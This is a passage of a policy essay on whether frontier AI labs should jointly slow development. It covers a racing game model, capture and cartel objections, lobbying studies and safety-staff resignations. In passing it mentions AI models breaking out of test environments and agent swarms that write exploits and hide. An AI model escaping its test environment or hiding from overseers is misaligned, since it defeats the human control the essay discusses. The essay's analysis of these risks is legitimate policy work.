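Amodei (2026) answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Both men could be right, since a company may make real sacrifices and still refuse the largest ones.

### A game between two companies

John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI's reason for coordinating was that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A simple game shows how the two remarks fit together.

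Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table lists A's payoff first. The numbers are invented, and they stand for everything a company cares about, including its profits and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| A races | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company prefers slowing together (a payoff of 3) to racing together (1). A company that slows alone gets 0, because it loses its position and its rival keeps creating the danger. The outcome depends heavily on *T*, the payoff for racing while the other company slows.

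#### When each company only doubts the other

Let *T* be 2, so that a company would rather share a slowdown than win a dangerous race. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A does better by slowing only if *p* is more than one half. Two companies that both want a slowdown may therefore keep racing merely because each doubts that the other will slow.

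Telling A in private that B wants to slow may not help. If A believes B doesn't know that A wants to slow too, A will expect B to race, and so A will race. This can happen even when B does know what A wants, if A doesn't know that B knows. A public statement that each company sees the other sign removes all these doubts. If it raises A's estimate of *p* from 0.3 to 0.8, the value of slowing rises from 0.9 to 2.4, while the value of racing rises only from 1.3 to 1.8. A now slows, although its preferences haven't changed.

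#### When cheating pays

Now suppose that winning the race alone is worth more than any other outcome, so *T* is 4. Racing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always exactly 1 more than the value of slowing. A should race even if it is certain that B will slow. Axios described the labs' situation as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", the name for a game with this structure. Both companies can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown, say so publicly and believe each other completely, but still race.

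Each company can learn from a joint statement that its rival prefers 3 to 1, but lowering *T* takes verification. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *q*, early enough that the other company can start racing again and both end up with 1. Cheating on a rival that has slowed is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. This is less than 3 when *q* is more than one third, so in this example even fairly unreliable inspectors would remove the temptation. They would have to be more reliable if they tended to catch cheats only after the cheat had built up a lead it could keep.

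The companies would still need the public statement because, even with good inspectors, a company that expects its rival to race will race as well. Inspection makes it safe to slow down if the rival is willing to do the same, and the common knowledge created by the statement gives each company reason to expect that its rival is willing.

#### What the signers made known

Schulman's claim is narrower than the third premise. He wrote of common knowledge about a *possible need* for coordination mechanisms, and a company can accept that such a need may arise but still intend to reject every specific limit. Most of the signers do not decide what their companies train. The endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic partly address this, because the companies do make those decisions, but a slowdown would also have to include rivals that did not endorse the statement.

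Mowshowitz thought that the drafters won such broad support by separating preparation from action, choosing "pacing" over words such as "pause", and leaving out the full extent of the danger. If the call is meant to create common knowledge among rivals, it is worth accepting much milder wording to gain many prominent signatories.

Soares objected that mild wording conceals what people have agreed to. He thought readers would take the statement's phrase "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant machines that could wipe out humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible and said this was deliberate. He preferred Soares's sentence but thought many signers would have refused to sign if it had included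 the word "stop".

Soares has the stronger argument about common knowledge. If people can sign a phrase with different meanings in mind, each reader learns only that the others accept its weakest meaning. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger if the aim was to get a first agreement that later texts could make more precise. Amodei's September essay did this, and rivals learned more about attitudes to an actual slowdown from Altman's and Musk's favourable replies than from the July signatures.

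The second and third premises are also in some tension. The game works only if each company prefers a joint slowdown, while the argument from self-interest requires that a slowdown would hurt the company. A company could expect to lose money from a joint slowdown and still want one because it fears the alternative. But it might also want one because it is ahead, and readers could not tell from its signature which reason it had.

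### "They could just stop"

Sacks told Altman and Amodei in September that if developers are so frightened, they could stop without asking anyone. This objection comes easily to people who doubt that AI needs new rules, such as Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who discussed the subject the day before the July statement appeared. He argues in Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini's *Steven Sinofsky* (2026) that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they don't yet fully understand. On that view, companies that think they are moving too fast should slow down on their own.

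The developers' answer follows from the game, in which a company that stops alone moves from a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0 while its rival continues. Anthropic made a similar point in a remark that circulated in commentary on Amodei's essay, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called the July statement reasonable because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own.

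People who raise this objection also often confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead during an American pause. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat in secret. Those are good reasons to worry about verification, but the proposal is still for both countries to pause.

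Even so, the developers' answer proves less than they suggest, because a lab can evidently stop for a while without a treaty. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. Mowshowitz understood the pause to be at least partial.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one lab publicly halt its capabilities work, define the halt in whatever way suits its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If other labs do not follow, the lab would resume training.

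The appeal of this is easier to see if the two-company game is repeated. If A slows alone for one period, it loses 1 point compared with racing. If B then joins, A gains 2 points in every later period. With five periods to come, slowing first is worthwhile if B's chance of joining is better than one in ten. This assumes that A loses nothing lasting in the first period and that B doesn't cheat afterwards, so a company in a very close race might reasonably want better odds. Still, the game is a poor argument against Irving's view, though it is a good one against a single lab stopping for ever.

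Irving concedes that companies may find his plan hard to adopt. A lab would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence.

The companies most concerned about alignment might also be able to arrange a pause among themselves. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, argues against demands that companies stop regardless of what their rivals do. But Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that such an arrangement is his next choice if governments cannot agree on a mutual pause. Competition law might obstruct it, as both Penington and Amodei have warned, and less cautious companies would not be part of it.

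### Limits that developers help to design

The argument for letting developers help with the design is that they know the practical details. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more openness about training, the pace of progress and the models that companies deploy internally, and then to build the capacity for international agreements that outsiders can verify. A regulator who thought only about product launches could miss the internal models. Schulman hoped that labs would start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved. Companies that had already tried a mechanism would find it harder to claim later that it was impossible.

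Karpf objects that the resulting designs look sound but cannot be enforced. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the game, inspectors deterred cheating because the rival could start racing again in time. Where the rival cannot, someone else has to punish the cheat, and an evaluator whom the company invited in has no power to do so.

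Amodei can answer that he does not want to rely on invitations. In September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies. In his November essay he proposes legislation that would include them, along with mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and notes that a White House accord had since advocated similar evaluators across the industry. Karpf's objection will stand until Congress passes a law with penalties.

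Developers may also favour limits that arrive too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises another of Amodei's essays for putting transparency rules first and binding rules later, even though he expected powerful AI within one or two years. California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT launched. The speed limit in Amodei's November proposals suggests that he has since moved towards his critics on this point, though Congress would still have to pass a bill.

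Workable designs don't have to come from the labs either. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, led a working group that studied much the same situation as the game, but with countries as the players. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes their scenario, in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that someone would detect a breach reasonably soon. The group concluded that a pause of at least ten years would be feasible. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train advanced models, and governments would gradually replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that can only run approved models.

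If the new chips worked as planned, even a thief could not practically use them to train a new frontier model, so a developer's goodwill would matter much less. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for limits on what happens inside a company, such as how far it lets AI systems direct their own research. It is less plausible for limits on hardware, which would depend more on the cooperation of chipmakers and governments.

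### The race to the top

Amodei also argues for taking developers' participation seriously because a careful company at the frontier can change how its rivals behave. He calls this a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so competitors copy the practices to keep up.

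His November essay describes how this works in recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and many joined because of some responsible practice, which Amodei calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen customers and the press put similar pressure on companies.

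The recruitment mechanism would reduce *T*, the payoff from racing while the rival slows. A company that raced alone would gain ground but lose some of the researchers it needed to stay ahead. If enough researchers cared, racing alone might become worth less than slowing together, and the companies would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from Amodei, who names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. In his review of the November essay, Mowshowitz similarly complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about AI more than he argues for it. Rivals seem less likely to slow their capabilities growth than to copy an easy practice to win over a few good engineers. Slowing down would be a much larger sacrifice, and some researchers would rather work wherever the models are most advanced.

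The larger difficulty, which Amodei himself raises, is that a leading company can put more pressure on its rivals to raise their standards but also speeds up the whole field. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but believes that its record vindicates the strategy overall.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distrusts such reasoning. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he attacks a fallback plan that Alexander defends, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can and use the lead to make it safe. He thinks this is equivalent to openly trying to dominate, since in both plans people who regard themselves as the good guys accelerate before the bad guys catch up.

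Amodei denies that the race to the top is a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Anthropic could therefore act on Buterin's worry without giving up the strategy, by accepting second place and less influence whenever staying in front would mean speeding up the field.

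## The view that developers take part to protect their own position

Karpf and Sacks both answered Amodei's September essay by accusing Anthropic of serving its own interests. Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies firmly, without letting them design the rules. Sacks instead wants the government to refuse them a framework of their own and let them slow down by themselves if they are worried. Other critics object mainly to the talk of human extinction, which they see as advertising or as a distraction from harm AI already causes. These charges need different evidence. For example, proof that a company lobbied for weak rules counts against the claim that it wants strict rules to crush its competitors.

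### Who should write the rules

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks that commercial interest predictably influences people with good intentions. He complains that all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. For instance, Amodei wants the government to require every lab to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather rely on public enforcement. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

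A rule that copies a company's existing practice costs that company least, but regulators can avoid giving the most careful firm this advantage only by leaving its good practices out of the rules. It helps to check whether people without a stake asked for the same thing. The 2023 pause letter, whose prominent signatories were mostly academics, had already called for outside experts to audit safety protocols, so the case for audits doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

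Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, asks in *The empty national AI policy framework* whether AI's rules will come from "those who wield its power" or from democratic institutions that answer to the public. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the White House's accord with AI companies left them free to define the scope of their own oversight. His publisher, the Brookings Institution, discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its donors, so he was arguing against the apparent interest of companies that help fund it.

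Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, also warns that lawmakers tend to define tomorrow by what they know today. This is a problem for anyone who would keep the companies at a distance, because developers know more than anyone about what they will release next. Karpf's principle rules out only inviting companies to draft the law, so a legislature can still get that knowledge by requiring them to disclose it and testify.

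Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, points out in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* that OpenAI always qualifies its calls for regulation, for example by limiting them to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold. These qualifiers exclude everything OpenAI already sells. West dislikes thresholds because they exempt large companies, while critics on the other side fear that the rules will burden small ones too heavily.

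### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

In the column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson recalls that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to license American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. He expects something similar in AI, because a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and a startup cannot. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", meaning that a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more.

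Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit costs every developer $20 million a year. One firm has revenue of $20 billion, and another has revenue of $40 million, of which $8 million is profit.

| Rule | Cost to the large firm | Cost to the small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays for the audit | 0.1% of revenue | 50% of revenue |
| Only developers that spend over $100 million on training a model pay for it | 0.1% of revenue | Nothing |
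| Every developer pays a fee of 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |

Under the first rule, the small firm's profit of $8 million becomes a loss of $12 million, and it will probably close. If the large firm then wins all the small firm's customers and keeps 30 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it gains $12 million, which is less than the $20 million it paid for the audit. If three such firms close, it gains $36 million and comes out $16 million ahead. A selfish incumbent should therefore support the rule only if the rule would remove enough competition.

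The second rule removes the advantage because only the large firm has to comply, a point critics sometimes overlook. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, attacks laws built around a training cost of $100 million, arguing that this sum is trivial for Anthropic but would put a startup out of business. But a startup that cannot afford such a training run would fall below the threshold and be exempt. Erickson likewise predicts that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and startups would not. That is a worry only if developers must reach the threshold to get approval. If the threshold determines who has to comply, startups benefit from falling below it.

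Amodei has given much the same reply. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he pointed to rules that cover only cutting-edge models, or only those above a certain level of training spending, and exempt less capable ones. He also wanted to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

A revenue threshold doesn't fully protect smaller firms. A challenger that has just crossed the threshold, with revenue of $500 million, would pay 4% of its revenue for the same audit, 40 times the large firm's share. Lawmakers might also lower the threshold later. An exempt startup that builds its products on Meta's open models could lose too if a rule led Meta to stop releasing them. The mechanism is therefore most plausible for middle-sized developers and for small firms that depend on a regulated one. It is least plausible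 as a way for Anthropic to hurt Google, which can easily afford the audits.

Erickson would prefer product liability, which grows with the damage a product does, and he finds it suspicious that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention it. He agrees with Khan on this, though she wants tougher regulators and he wants fewer. Dickinson takes a similar position in preferring existing general law. But liability has its own bias, in favor of small firms. If the firm with $40 million of revenue causes $1 billion of damage, it will go bankrupt and most of its victims will get nothing. It also has less reason than a rich company to prevent a disaster of that size.

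#### Believers and profiteers

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies an old theory of regulation known as "Bootleggers and Baptists", which holds that firms trying to raise their rivals' costs do better with sincere allies. Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought them wrong, and bootleggers quietly welcomed the ban because it closed their legal competitors. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

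Erickson thinks the two groups overlap in AI. He writes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and also fund the movement to regulate AI. The overlap gives them a conflict of interest, but their funding is consistent with sincere belief as well as a commercial plan. People who feared AI might well invest in the developer they considered most careful and also fund campaigners.

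### Slowing together as a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to compete less, usually by restricting supply to keep prices high. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids such agreements. Sacks accused the labs of wanting to suspend that law so they could form a cartel, and Trent called Amodei's plan for coordinated limits on progress "a cartel with a chaplain". Erickson finds the best evidence in Amodei's essay, which says it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least made them possible.

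The two-company game that supporters use to justify pacing also strengthens the objection. In that game, both companies do better if they both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Members of a cartel are in the same position. Inspectors who can catch a lab secretly racing towards a dangerous capability can also catch one secretly improving its products to win customers. Reliable verification would therefore stabilise either kind of agreement, and customers would wait longer for better models under both. The benefit to customers would depend on how dangerous the models developed at a faster pace would have been.

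The terms of an agreement would reveal more about its purpose. A safety agreement can leave companies free to compete on price and to sell any service their existing models can provide. It can also let a public authority tighten its limits when the companies would rather relax them. A cartel would want to control prices or keep out newcomers. Government involvement does not by itself distinguish the two, since a government board long protected the airlines from new competitors.

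Amodei's defenders can reply that a limit on frontier models constrains the leading company most. That depends on whether the limit applies to how capable models may be or to how fast they may improve. If the leader's models score 100 on some scale and improve by 20 points a year, a follower that starts at 90 and improves by 25 catches up in two years when there is no limit. If no model may exceed 110, the leader stops after six months and the follower draws level less than four months later. If neither company may improve by more than 10 points a year, the follower never catches up.

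Amodei's pacing is a speed limit, which would preserve Anthropic's lead if it applied equally to everyone. A limit on only the most capable models would suit Anthropic less, because a follower could go at full speed until it caught up. Erickson estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. With a gap that small, the leaders would soon lose their lead if only they slowed down, so they would have a selfish reason to insist that the slowdown cover Meta too. They would also have a safety reason if Meta's next model would be just as dangerous.

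Trent finds the same ambiguity in Amodei's treatment of China, which combines an offer of mutual limits with tighter chip controls. He reads this as a way to slow everyone outside the club. But a government might adopt both policies simply because it doubted that China would keep its word.

### Evidence about how companies influence policy

Erickson and Trent argue mostly from incentives. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts who had watched the companies at work. They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in the United States.

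| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or offering their own voluntary policies as the starting point for any law. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

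The interviews give little support to Erickson's version of the charge. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One, an economist at a think tank, thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. The other argued that developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had no use for barriers. The second argument is weaker now than in early 2024, since Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf.

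The experts heard far more lobbying against rules than for them. A congressional staffer reported that trade associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A developer can therefore publicly endorse a rule while its trade association opposes it. When California proposed SB 1047, a bill with narrow duties for the largest developers, large parts of the industry fought it, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose case against a central AI regulator would be stronger if companies often used regulation to protect themselves, finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

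These findings come from a small, non-random sample, and the team looked only for harmful influence. The study records which channels experts had noticed, but it cannot establish how much any channel changed a law.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how Birhane and colleagues used a different source, news articles published around large international AI events. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared the industry's methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Others can check news coverage, but it leaves out meetings that journalists never hear about.

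#### Safety work as a substitute for law

A company might also use safety research itself to hold off regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examined company statements, policy submissions and laws using the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing what the law will be. File-sharing networks, for example, used technology to try to avoid copyright law. Wu put lobbying in the second category, and Yew and Judge add AI evaluations, alignment techniques and open-source releases to it.

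The best example for this view is how companies talk about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Developers present these tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards under the company's own policy, but describe the science of testing as "nascent" when governments propose binding rules. Amodei gave this as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in his 2024 response to SB 1047, and OpenAI had also used the word "nascent" in a submission the year before. On this view, funding more research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific while legislation is delayed.

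Both descriptions could be accurate, since testers may measure some abilities well and others badly. But that would justify binding rules for the abilities they can measure, and it doesn't explain why the company should decide when the science is ready. Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and they focus more on what the techniques do for a company than on what its staff intend. Amodei has since partly moved away from the position they criticised, as his September 2026 essay asked Congress to require third-party audits.

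Developers can also try to shift legal duties to the companies that deploy their general-purpose models, as one of Wei's interviewees, at a European think tank, described. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model of a company that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. In this model, weak safety standards for the specialist alone can reduce safety. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance compared with no regulation, because they commit each company to doing its part. Refusing all rules for fear of capture could therefore leave even the companies worse off.

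Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, accepts that researchers, politicians and the public want safety rules, but argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. The paper offers no new measurements. It describes the injustices that captured rules would probably create and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, so a rule that favours a large lab is captured only if the lab used its power to get it and the gain is unjust. Critics of Amodei's proposals have mostly shown that Anthropic could benefit, which is not enough to meet this definition.

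### Talk of extinction as advertising

The suspicion that labs use fear to sell their products dates from at least 2023. *Language Models* (2023), a beginner's guide, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who reported that some sceptics saw the warnings as "a kind of backdoor marketing tactic". Their reasoning is that a chatbot that might destroy humanity must be impressive. Trent thinks the warnings now also help persuade investors that the technology is valuable, recruits that the work matters and lawmakers that they need the labs' advice. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* says that Amodei's fears are convenient because they crush his competition.

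The warnings have obvious drawbacks as advertising to the general public. Another of Amodei's critics, named Baker in the Fortune article, blames his statements for turning people against AI. Erickson cites a CNBC report that Anthropic would list the backlash against AI among the risks to its investors. The warnings may also have reduced Anthropic's sales. Trent reports that when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models, the AI scientist Yann LeCun mockingly said that the fear-mongering had finally worked. These drawbacks make it harder to believe that fear is simply good for business, but they don't disprove the charge, because investors and recruits may still respond well to a message that alarms everyone else.

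Even if developers take part to protect their own position, AI may still be dangerous. A company that sells locks has a selfish reason to talk about burglary, but burglaries may still be rising, and customers can check the police figures for themselves. Trent likewise considers the danger separately from the motive when he concedes that swarms of AI agents able to write exploits and hide are a real security problem, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of who profits from discussing it.

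### Talk of extinction as a distraction

Other critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from less dramatic subjects. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends paying attention to existential risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords also thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, has a related fear that the language of safety makes exploitative systems look respectable.

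*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's risks.

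The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs also rose slightly, by 0.18 points. It should have fallen if fear of catastrophe pushed out other fears.

The second experiment gave the distraction claim some support. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment repeated the question with 4,800 new participants and found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. Participants in all its groups thought immediate harms were more likely than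 existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public stop caring about present harms. Critics of the industry usually worry more about officials, whose time and budgets are limited. *Brainrot* (2026), for example, argues that technology companies and other organisations influence which AI risks get priority in policy. One of Wei's interviewees, who studies AI ethics, similarly complained that a focus on generated text and images leaves police, military and surveillance uses of AI unexamined. A minister could remain as worried about biased software as before but have less time to work on it because of meetings about extinction. Testing this claim about officials would require records of how legislators and agencies divided their hearings, money and staff before and after the labs' warnings.

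## The view that concerned staff should demand more, or leave

Some critics accept that lab employees are frightened but object to what they do about it. Nate Soares thinks the statements that many staff can agree to sign are so soft that they mislead the public. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, argues that worried researchers are helping to drive a race they believe could end in disaster, and urges them to quit.

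### Why joint statements go soft

Soares criticised *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reproduced the criticism with his own replies. Apart from their dispute over "emerging risks" and the word "stop", they disagreed about these phrases:

| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "that outcome is not guaranteed" | Experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90% | He agreed that this was the softest sentence |
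| "To realize AI's potential" | Treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside" |
| "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Makes superintelligence seem manageable by ordinary methods | Both help a little, and nobody called them sufficient |
| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends the companies have the problem under control | A pitch to the White House, which already had a policy to build on |
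| "pace" | A weasel word | A strong choice |

Soares was glad the statement existed and praised the sentence about AI development outrunning human control. But he compared the signers to bridge engineers. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement with the prospect of better commutes.

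Jacob Coxon's case is a rare test of this charge, because he signed the July statement and then wrote on his own six weeks later. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post, which accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Readers could not have inferred this from the July statement. The Hugging Face break-in was already public when he signed, so it cannot explain the change in tone, although he may have become more worried over the summer.

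#### Hubinger speaks without leaving

Employment alone doesn't explain the soft wording, however. Evan Hubinger still led alignment science at Anthropic when he wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

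Hubinger kept his job and his shares, so he gave up much less than Coxon did. His estimate was not very unusual. Nolan compares it to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of AI. Hubinger's disclosure that the company had no plan was more important, because he was in a better position than almost anyone to know. He made it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing down, though he may well have been writing it already.

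One employee can therefore be much blunter than a thousand who have to agree on a text. The July signers could also add personal comments, some of which were far stronger than the statement, but only 70 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* added one. Employees who want to meet Soares's standard without resigning could at least write down what they think the danger is and whether they would rather every lab stopped.

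### The Right to Warn letter

Speaking out used to carry a more obvious financial risk. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing. By his account, the shares he put at risk made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

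Vox published the terms that May. Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the agreement. The essayist gwern remained suspicious, noting that as of July 2025 OpenAI had still not renounced its power to bar former staff from selling their shares. A departing employee may worry about being unable to sell shares almost as much as about losing them.

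In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other people published the Right to Warn letter. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
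- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter revealed little about the company's models. That August, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He also told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, even a lab's technical papers may be softened in the way Soares complains of.

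### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares after only four months at the company. Axios pointed out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares.

Coxon did not expose any wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. His account describes a workplace's mood, so outsiders can check it only by asking other people who worked there. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, called the account "broadly accurate".

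The counter on X showed more than 100 million views of the post within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher who made nearly the same complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg argues that this was because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and because widely shared beliefs can spread simply through people seeing them repeatedly. The size of the audience is therefore no evidence that Coxon was more credible than Leike. It did get politicians' attention, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days.

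Mrinank Sharma's letter about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 attracted about a million views. Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't explain exactly why he was leaving, so the letter gave the company few claims to answer. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

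#### David Robinson

David Robinson knew OpenAI's safety procedures unusually well. In three and a half years there, he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his resignation, he also led the drafting of the company's current policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. He gave up a senior job, but after so long he had probably earned many of his shares.

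In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). More capable systems make those failures larger. He wanted labs to be more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

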